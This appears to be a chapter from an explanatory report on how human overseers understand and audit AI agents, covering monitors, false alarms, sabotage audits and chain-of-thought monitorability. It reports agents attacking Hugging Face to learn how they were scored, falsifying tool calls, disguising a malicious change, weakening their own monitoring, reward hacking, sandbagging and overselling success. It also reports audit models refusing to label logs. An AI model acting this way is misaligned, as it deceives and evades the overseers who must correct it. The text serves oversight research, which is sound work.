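The examples in this table come from the kettle run, in which the agent refunded $40 at step 4 without the photo the rules required. The numbers are invented.

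| Job | What the overseer decides | What the explanation must supply | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving an action beforehand | Whether to allow it | The action's effects, whether anyone can undo them, and which requirements lack evidence | "This pays out $40. The rules require a photo, and the customer hasn't sent one." |
| Supervising a run | Whether to let the agent continue | What has changed, in time to act on it | "The policy lookup failed, and the agent is going ahead without the rules." |
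| Auditing many runs | Which runs to read, and how common a problem is | The same facts about every run, with pointers to the evidence | "61 of 5,000 refunds for damage have no photo." |
| Investigating an incident | Why it happened, and whether it would happen again | A cause that fits the evidence better than its rivals do | "The agent still refunds when we delete the exception for damage." |

Someone approving an action mostly needs a justification for it. For example, if a refund requires a photo and the photo is missing, the refund shouldn't go out, whatever led the agent to propose it.

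In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A company could learn more by planting requests that should be refused and measuring how often people approve them. If a clerk approves 93% of an agent's ordinary refund requests and 90% of planted ones that lack a required photo, the agent's explanations are barely helping the clerk spot bad requests.

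An explanation also has to reach the supervisor in time. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning can therefore arrive after someone has merged the agent's code, leaving the supervisor to review the change after the fact.

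Some warning signs need little explanation. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says that a monitor should raise an alarm when an agent is refused access and then tries another route. Two entries in the trace, the refusal and the next attempt, are enough to explain that alarm. Other behaviour is harder to show a supervisor, such as slow attempts that never look dramatic, or an authorised tool used in a way nobody intended. Arora adds that many organisations never specify what their agents may do, so the monitor has no definite rule to check against.

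### What human reviewers miss

Explanations can make people trust an AI more without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The study is old and didn't involve agents, but the participants who liked explanations that misdescribed the simulated rescue agents had a similar problem.

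Code review may encourage the same mistake. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI point out that a coding agent usually submits its work with its own description of what it did and why. They argue that reviewers who read this description tend to go along with the agent's stated intentions. They base this argument on a safety analysis of companies' public documents, not an experiment. Still, reviewers could take the easy precaution of looking at the code and writing down their concerns before they open the agent's description.

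*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) directly tested whether people could tell if someone had sabotaged a research project by reading its long trace. The auditors also had AI-written audits to help them. Over 104 audits, they scored an AUROC of 0.588, which means they would rate a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found about 25% of the major mechanisms of sabotage.

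The second number matters more for explanation, because if an auditor rightly suspects a project but can't say what is wrong with it, nobody can repair it or check the accusation. The first 11 audits used a different protocol with less help, but leaving them out hardly changes the results (0.583 and 26.5%).

These auditors had logs of file changes and terminal activity but no complete record of private reasoning or of conversations with agents. Many companies will work under the same conditions. Someone had also hidden the sabotage, so the results don't measure how well people find ordinary mistakes.

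In a related test, auditors' confidence was a poor guide to whether code had been sabotaged. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a benchmark in which language models, and people assisted by them, audited nine machine-learning projects and sabotaged variants of them. Some of the people were badly overconfident, as was Gemini 3.1, which flagged almost everything as suspicious and often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20% despite instructions to give more cautious numbers. An overseer who receives such a report would do better to ignore the percentage and look at the lines of code it cites.

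Cheating that agents don't try hard to hide is easier to catch. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The agents had permission to do this, and a review panel that saw only their finished submissions cleared 33 of 505 runs that cheated, or 6.5%. (A panel that rejected everything would clear 0%, so this number is only half of what a company needs to know.)

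Full traces helped reviewers catch cheating that wasn't apparent from the finished work. In a follow-up analysis of 30 submissions that had fooled the panel, reviewers with the full trace caught 21 and passed nine. In those nine cases, reading more of the history didn't always settle whether the agent's method supported its scientific claim, and even a complete and accurate account of an agent's actions is not enough if the reader can't tell whether they were legitimate.

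Choosing carefully what people read also helps. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that sending people only the cases a monitor had flagged raised detection by about 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to establish why. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used AI agents to analyse this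 material, with roughly $400,000 in API credits provided by OpenAI.

Of the roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 joined the attack. They might have been trying to steal the answers to their tasks or to find out how the test was scored. Either motive would make the attack look sensible, which is the same problem as in Davidson's example of Larry's haircut and cream soda. METR concludes that the agents seem to have been trying to learn about the scoring.

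Good evidence for this is that, before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, so they had little reason to steal it. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve the way the rules required, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. They were probably often right, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended weakness.

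The agents lacked a way to get credit for the answers. They had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They raised this worry repeatedly in their reasoning and messages. They hoped that records of other agents' runs, stored at Hugging Face, would contain clues about how the scorer worked. The attack also grew out of projects they had already set up to fool the scorer.

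One agent's later behaviour fits this too. It had assigned many other agents to these projects, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When the search found no connection, the agent seemed to lose interest. This is the sort of evidence that Anscombe's chain of means and ends requires. But the transcript ends soon afterwards, and METR points out that the agent may have run out of budget.

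The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never inspected transcripts, so they could have submitted the answers they had and received full marks. An investigator who knew only how the test worked would have seen no reason for the agents to learn more about the scoring, and might well have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators needed a record of the agents' beliefs to find their actual motive.

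The reasoning text is better evidence here than in many other cases. The agents paid close attention to how their recorded actions would look to a scorer, but they didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning, and they apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it. If so, they had less reason to write it for show, though it could still omit some of what influenced them.

An agent's motive for joining the attack may differ from the motive for starting it. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. The investigators found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the others' research, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

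In Malle's terms, the investigation gives the agents' reasons but not the causal history of those reasons, which is the part of the explanation that someone trying to prevent the next attack needs most. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. Nobody tested this, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

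A counterfactual test would strengthen the conclusion about motive. This would mean putting agents back in the same situation, telling them truthfully that the scorer ignores transcripts, and checking whether they still target Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that they couldn't query and that OpenAI said it had deactivated after the incident. So their conclusion depends on the record and on how well they read it.

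### Weaknesses in the investigation

Three investigators had six days to go through 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of those pages.

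METR caught several errors by analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other mistakes remain, and believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent, using the same model, review the case. It showed the same bias, suggesting that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

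This bias matters a great deal for a question about motive, because a reader that adopts an agent's perspective will tend to report the agent's stated reasons as its real ones. The argument from the answers is less vulnerable, because a person can check the dates and messages to see whether the agents had a working method before the attack. The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose, though they didn't notice it doing so.

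The data had gaps as well. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which would over-represent attackers. For the third visit, it supplied a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message channel. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on that channel. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts cover only those that found the channel, so they give little basis for working out why the others didn't join in.

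About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they know their search missed some, and subtler falsifications would be harder to detect. The falsified entries probably don't undermine the conclusion about motive, which is based on messages and reasoning from many agents.

Readers of the public report can follow its argument about motive but can't check most of the material behind it. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, with paraphrases of some others.

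Other developers may try to automate such investigations further. *How good are slop-vestigators?* scores AI investigators partly by how many of the findings in a human-written report on a swarm of OpenAI agents they can recover from the logs. The researchers extracted 40 findings from the report and dropped two that nobody could have discovered from the logs. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the swarm came from an internal deployment. To test whether these models were protecting their developer, the researchers replaced OpenAI's name with Anthropic's throughout the logs. OpenAI's models were also less likely to blame Anthropic, which suggests that they are generally reluctant to assign blame rather than biased towards OpenAI.

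A developer with full access to an agent may still be unable to explain what it did. In October 2026, after two of its coding agents had weakened safety monitoring, OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and planned further tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

### False alarms in automated review

Most companies will never spend $400,000 on one incident, but many will want a language model to read all their logs. Such monitors do well on standard tests. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of agent transcripts that people have labelled for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

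In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A November 2026 news report from OpenTools, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, appears to describe the same study. It reports a detection rate of about 98% for reward hacking, but with three false alarms for every two real catches.

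Both of those numbers can be true because innocent runs usually far outnumber guilty ones. Let b be the share of runs that cheat, d the share of cheats the monitor catches, and f the share of innocent runs it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose 2% of 100,000 runs cheat, and the monitor catches 98% of them but also flags 3% of the rest. The monitor then produces 1,960 catches and 2,940 false alarms, which is about the ratio in the news report. The next table shows the results for 10,000 runs when d is 98% and f is 5%.

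| Share of runs that cheat | Real catches | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,900 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Published results fall near both ends of this table. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in about half its runs, one model reached its answers without doing the work, and another did so in about one run in eight. People checked every alarm for these two models by hand and found them all correct, 49 for the first model and 14 for the second.

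Reward hacking was much rarer in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), where the developer found four confirmed cases, all on the same task, in 4,352 runs of its own agent. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% would raise about 217 false alarms over those runs. The developer had taken precautions against cheating, so other agents may cheat more often. But a company can't assume alarms will be as reliable in ordinary use as in a test where half the runs involved cheating.

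The kind of evidence behind an alarm also matters. The detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* mostly caught fabrication, which the paper defines as a correct value that appears neither in anything the agent read nor in the output of any code it ran. To test this provenance check, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no source, and only 2 of 45 in which code had produced it. A reviewer can verify such an alarm by searching the trace for the value.

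An explanation can save reviewers a lot of work even if it doesn't cover the agent's motives. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 500 false alarms take about 167 hours. If each alarm points to the relevant lines and the reviewer needs only one minute, the same 500 take a little over eight hours. Measuring review time would be a good way to test whether explanations help reviewers, provided the experimenter also counts the real cases they dismiss because the explanation made them hurry.

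Honest failures are a likely source of false alarms. An agent that reports success after a broken test may have cheated or misread the output. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. It counts an attempt to cheat as a positive even if it didn't raise the score, since an overseer would want to know about it. According to the paper's full title, a more capable monitor is better at telling cheating from failure.

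Some claims fall between a lie and a mistake. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, model judges checked 8,600 real coding transcripts for behaviours that included overselling success, where the agent makes overconfident or misleading claims about its work. The message at step 5 of the kettle run, "I've checked that you are eligible", could count as this. A judge has to decide how serious such a message is, and reasonable people might disagree.

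Hall and Thompson conclude that automated auditors aren't suitable where an overseer must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a problem is. The estimate can correct for known errors:

b = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a monitor flags 6.9% of runs. If it catches 98% of the runs that involve cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then about 2% of runs involve cheating. This estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 4%, the same alarms imply that about 3% of runs involve cheating. A company therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on its own logs, by having people read a random sample of runs, before it can trust the estimate.

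*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a quick first check that determines when to run a full audit. In two simulated systems, it cut token use by 82% and 86% without losing any detections. However, in another set of results, 14 of 59 detections came only from the audit model's refusal to assess the trace. A refusal may be a useful signal, but a reviewer learns nothing from it about what the agent did. Refusals can also stop an audit altogether. Hall and Thompson had to leave out two of Anthropic's newer models because those models refused to label the logs.

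People can still contribute after an automated monitor has scored an agent's transcripts. In an auditing exercise on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the researchers needed a human auditor to catch two of the models set up as saboteurs. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts that the automated system had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

### Detection without reasoning text

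A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be judging what the agent wrote more than what it did. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, discuss results from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark that makes it possible to compare the two. Its creators had prompted agents to cheat on tasks at a computer's command line, then showed language-model judges three versions of the traces. These are the shares of cheating runs that the judges caught at a false-positive rate of 5%:

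| What the judge could read | Cheating caught |
| --- | --- |
| Actions, reasoning and the prompt to cheat | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, without that prompt | 62% |
| Actions only | 44% |

The fair comparison is between 62% and 44%, because a real monitor wouldn't see an instruction to cheat. It's still imperfect, because some hints survived when a language model rewrote the reasoning to remove open references to hacking. Those hints may not have mattered much, since the judges caught 71% on a smaller set from which Belenky and colleagues had filtered out traces that contained them.

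Belenky and colleagues also trained a small network to detect cheating. It caught 83% of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning and 9% when it couldn't. Part of that drop occurred because the network had learned to rely on the missing text. A second network, trained without the reasoning, caught 23%. The cheats it missed mostly consisted of ordinary steps, such as listing and opening files, which look the same in honest work.

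In the MALT transcripts, by contrast, METR found that access to reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because reward hacking leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging may leave none. The choice of measure may also explain some of the disagreement. On Terminal-Wrench, removing the reasoning lowered the judges' AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.92, so they could still rank most cheating runs above most honest ones. The large drop appears only when the monitor is allowed few false alarms, which is how a company with many logs would have to use it.

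The text helps partly because agents often disclose their shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs that two judges both labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. An auditor shouldn't accept that description as a justification, but can use it to find the part of the work to check.

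Companies that see only a summary of an agent's reasoning, as Codex users do, can't assume that their monitors will perform as well as monitors that read the original. A developer with access to both could run the same monitor on each and publish the difference in performance.

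## Does explaining itself make an agent perform worse?

Overseers catch some problems only when they can read an agent's reasoning, so a developer may want an agent that explains itself even if it completes fewer tasks. Whether explaining itself makes the agent complete fewer tasks depends on how the developer obtains the explanation.

### What counts as a performance cost

The performance cost of explanation is the success a developer gives up, at equal computing cost, by requiring a minimum quality of explanation. Let S(a) be the share of tasks that agent a completes, K(a) the computation it uses per task and Q(a) the quality of its explanations. With a budget B and a minimum quality q,

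cost(q) = max{S(a) : K(a) ≤ B} − max{S(a) : K(a) ≤ B and Q(a) ≥ q}

If the best agent within the budget completes 80% of tasks, and the best one with good enough explanations completes 74%, requiring those explanations lowers the completion rate by 6 percentage points.

The computation budget matters because writing text uses part of it. An agent that writes three times as much text may complete more tasks, but an agent that writes nothing could use the same computation for a larger network or a second attempt. Few of the experiments below compare the two at equal computation.

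This cost can't be negative, because the first term already covers agents that explain themselves well. Experiments sometimes find that an agent performs better when it explains itself. In those cases, the silent agent in the comparison was not the best one available for the budget, and the true cost could be zero.

Developers can get explanations in several ways, which affect performance differently:

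| Approach | Can it change the action? | Where a cost could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining afterwards | No, if the agent never reads the explanation | Extra computation |
| Reasoning in words before acting | Yes | Time, computation and misleading thoughts |
| Training for legibility | Yes | Giving up methods that readers can't follow |
| Using a simpler policy | Yes | Situations the simpler policy can't handle |

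### Explaining afterwards

Suppose the agent has issued the $40 kettle refund and a second model then writes an explanation of why. The agent sampled its action a_t from the policy π(a_t | s_t). The second model samples its text e from another distribution, p(e | s_t, a_t), which takes the action as given. The policy does not depend on e, so the quality of the explanation does not affect the refund.

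That holds only if the explanation is kept separate from the agent. An explanation added to the agent's context can affect later steps. For example, an agent that has just read "the customer was eligible" may be less likely to notice that it should reverse the refund. Training the agent's own network to write explanations can also change the parameters that determine its actions. A developer can avoid both problems by having a separate model write the explanation from a copy of the trace.

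The second model still uses computation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring, which examines tool calls and any available reasoning, adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the work it monitors. If both had to fit within a fixed computation budget, the agent would get 1/1.2, or about 83%, of what it could otherwise use. Monitoring is a different task from explaining, but both require a model to read the trace, so the figure gives a rough idea of how much computation explaining would add.

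This cheap approach also gives an overseer the weakest evidence about causes, though it may be enough for deciding whether to reverse one refund.

### Did accuracy ever have to cost interpretability?

Before anyone built agents from language models, researchers argued about whether understandable models had to be less accurate. Many thought so, because they believed the most accurate models were too complicated to understand. In "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models" (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that people often assumed this trade-off without showing it. One of her examples was a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which showed accuracy falling as explainability rose but had no numbers on its axes and no data behind it.

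Rudin's best-known counterexample is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Rudin argued that complicated models often have no real advantage on data like these, which have a modest number of meaningful columns.

She also argued more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Something similar may be true of agents, since many policies presumably complete the same share of refunds, and some must be easier to follow than others. But a developer who rewards only completed refunds has no reason to expect training to produce one of the easier ones.

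Her objection to explaining opaque models applies better here. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and one that always agreed could replace the model. The decision trees used to approximate wordless policies have this weakness. Her point that people can repair what they understand also applies. Stein and colleagues found the file of answers in the Terminal-Bench traces because they could read what the agents had done, and the scores alone would not have revealed it.

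Her evidence that the loss is often small doesn't transfer well to most agents, because no short list of rules can handle an angry customer's email or fix an unfamiliar program. The loss can be small when someone has already reduced the situation to a few meaningful facts. In "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that played simple control games, including a version of Pong that described the ball and paddles in numbers instead of pixels. The trees performed as well as the networks. When such a tree plays the game itself, its path explains each move exactly, because the same model chose the move.

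A company can use this for the structured parts of an agent's job. The rule about damaged goods needs only a delivery date, a reason and a photo, so an ordinary program could refuse any refund that lacks a required photo while the language model handles the conversation. Step 4 of the kettle run would then have failed with a message about what was missing. This seems to me clearly better than hoping the model follows the rule and explaining afterwards why it didn't, although a badly written rule would also block customers who had emailed their photo.

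### When reasoning in words helps

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, an early method for mixing thoughts with tool use, by giving the same language model example runs with the thoughts either included or removed. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best version with thoughts completed 71% of tasks and the best without them 45%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to break a goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done.

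The gain was much smaller on HotpotQA, where the model looked up facts to answer questions. It got 27.4% of them exactly right with thoughts and 25.7% without. These results are from 2022. The agents with thoughts also wrote more text, so the comparison didn't hold computation equal.

Later evidence also suggests that the benefit depends on the task. In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool, which only gives the model somewhere to write before its next action. On τ-bench's airline tasks, which have complicated rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 37% to 57% when Anthropic combined the tool with a prompt showing how to reason about those rules. On the simpler retail tasks, the tool alone raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. The kettle refund resembles the retail tasks, so writing about it first probably wouldn't help the agent much.

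Writing out its reasoning helps an agent most when it can't keep track of the task otherwise. The text is also more informative in those cases because the agent depends on it, as METR found with hints that were too complicated to use without writing out the steps. The explanation then adds no extra work, since the agent would have to write the text anyway.

### When it gets in the way

Verbal reasoning worsens performance on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested language models on tasks from psychology in which people do worse when they have to put their thinking into words. In one, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and judges whether new strings follow it too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. Reasoning may not account for the whole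 gap, since these are different models, but the team also found drops in accuracy when the same model switched from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning.

A plausible explanation is that the model has learned many weak regularities that no short rule captures. When it writes down a rule, that rule influences its answer and is worse than what it had already learned. Not every task that causes problems for people had this effect, so human difficulties are only a rough guide.

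Agents can also think when they should be acting. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,018 runs on software tasks and scored how far each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of getting information from its surroundings. Some agents kept planning without acting. Others issued several actions at once without waiting for results, or gave up because they predicted failure. Runs with higher overthinking scores succeeded less often. Hard tasks could cause both the overthinking and the failure, but Cuadron and colleagues also report that choosing the attempt with less overthinking improved performance by almost 30%. Task difficulty can't explain a difference between attempts at the same task, though an agent may deliberate more when an attempt is already going badly.

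A refund agent can often remedy this by gathering evidence. It would do better to ask for a photo of the kettle than to write four paragraphs about whether the kettle is likely to be broken. Its trace would also be easier to check, because it would contain evidence rather than speculation.

### Acting and describing at once

A robot could describe its movements as it makes them. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about three billion parameters to imitate an expert moving blocks around a board with a robot arm. One version produced only movements, while another also produced a short description, such as "move the yellow heart left to the green circle".

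They measured how closely the direction of each predicted movement matched the expert's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction:

| Set-up | Movement only | Movement and description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse movements (10 steps per dimension) | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| Medium movements (25 steps) | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| Fine movements (50 steps) | 0.015 | 0.011 |
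| Fine movements, after training on questions about robot scenes | 0.011 | 0.160 |

Describing the movement usually helped, but even the best score is poor. A similarity of 0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, which is close to no relation. Wulff and colleagues didn't test whether the robot completed its tasks, so the results don't measure the loss in performance defined above.

The order of the two outputs suggests why describing might help. With fine movements and no extra training, similarity was 0.038 when the model produced the movement first and 0.011 when it produced the description first. A description produced after the movement can't guide it, so if the small difference is real, the benefit comes from what the network learns by training on both tasks. The robot might then keep the benefit even if it stopped producing descriptions.

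Nothing in this training makes the two outputs agree, so the model can describe a push to the left while moving the arm to the right. Wulff and colleagues leave measuring such mismatches to future work.

### Training for legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of training a model directly for legibility. They first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

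To prevent this, the team used a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how convincing they are:

1. **Split the problems.** The prover trains on one half and the verifier on the other.
2. **Train the verifier.** It sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
3. **Train the prover.** A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.
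4. **Repeat.** The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state, so the verifier faces the latest tricks and the prover faces a tougher verifier.

The sneaky role stops the helpful one from scoring well through style alone. If a confident tone earned high scores, sneaky solutions would be written in that tone too, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it.

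In the version that worked best, the program subtracts the average verifier score for the problem from each solution's score. Solutions at or below the average get −1 whether or not they are correct. The others get their adjusted score, with a minus sign if their correctness doesn't fit the role. Here is how that works for four invented solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
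| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and clear | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect but plausible | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect and confused | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A prover in the helpful role gets a lower reward for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for an incorrect one that is plausible. If it can solve a problem only by an obscure method, it therefore learns not to use that method, which is one way legibility could reduce accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier then improved less reliably from round to round.

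Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more quickly and correctly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and were correct much more often. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

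The loss of accuracy could be smaller than this experiment suggests, because the prover had to solve the problem and convince the reader in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. This might avoid any loss of accuracy, but the proof would then be an explanation written afterwards and, like other such explanations, weak evidence of what caused the answer.

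Even the original game trains the prover to justify its answer, since a reader can check a legible solution however the prover reached it. That is usually enough for a maths problem, but someone overseeing an agent that handles refunds often also needs to know how the agent reached its decision.

The method also needs problems with known answers. A shop could use old refund cases that staff had already settled, with a sneaky agent that issues improper refunds and defends them convincingly. But the experiment covered only one set of easy maths problems, so legibility learned there may not carry over to a run of several hundred actions.

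### What it costs to keep reasoning monitorable

A developer may care less about whether each step is easy to read than about whether a monitor can use the text to catch misbehaviour. Researchers call this monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes that it is about to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

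*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score two parts of monitorability, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. "The kettle is damaged, so refund it" is legible, but its coverage is poor because it doesn't mention the photo. Frontier models scored high on both in 2025. Good coverage doesn't prove that the text caused the output.

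Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider it in design decisions. A model could get better at a task by doing more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures to look for this. The first is how well a model performs without any chain of thought, because a model that can solve a problem that way has less need to write out its reasoning. The second is how well the model can control what its chain of thought looks like.

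Models performed better without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so this threat to monitorability comes from ordinary progress. Some changes to model architecture also improved performance without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI says the measures of both abilities are imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

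If that is right, developers will have to give up more performance to keep agents monitorable as agents improve. A developer loses nothing by keeping written reasoning while agents need it, but once the best agents can do without it, keeping them monitorable may mean passing up improvements that competitors adopt.

The effect of reinforcement learning is not settled, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve reasoning text even when no one trains for that.

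OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had read the reasoning during part of the training for some of OpenAI's recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that this had not damaged monitorability.

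Developers may be able to train for monitorability without rewarding appearances. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain of thought C reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output Y:

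I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an agent refunds half of all claims, a reader who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about each one. If reading the chain of thought lets the reader predict the outcome with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the text provided 0.53 bits of information. A stock phrase that appears before every decision doesn't reduce the reader's uncertainty.

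Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning Bakker and Anwar had deliberately degraded. However, a model can score well on this measure without giving reasons for its actions. "I'm going to refund this" supplies the full bit of information if it is always true, but it doesn't explain why the refund is due. A developer who used this training would want to check what kind of information had increased, and to compare the agent's success rate before and after.

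### GPT-6 Astra

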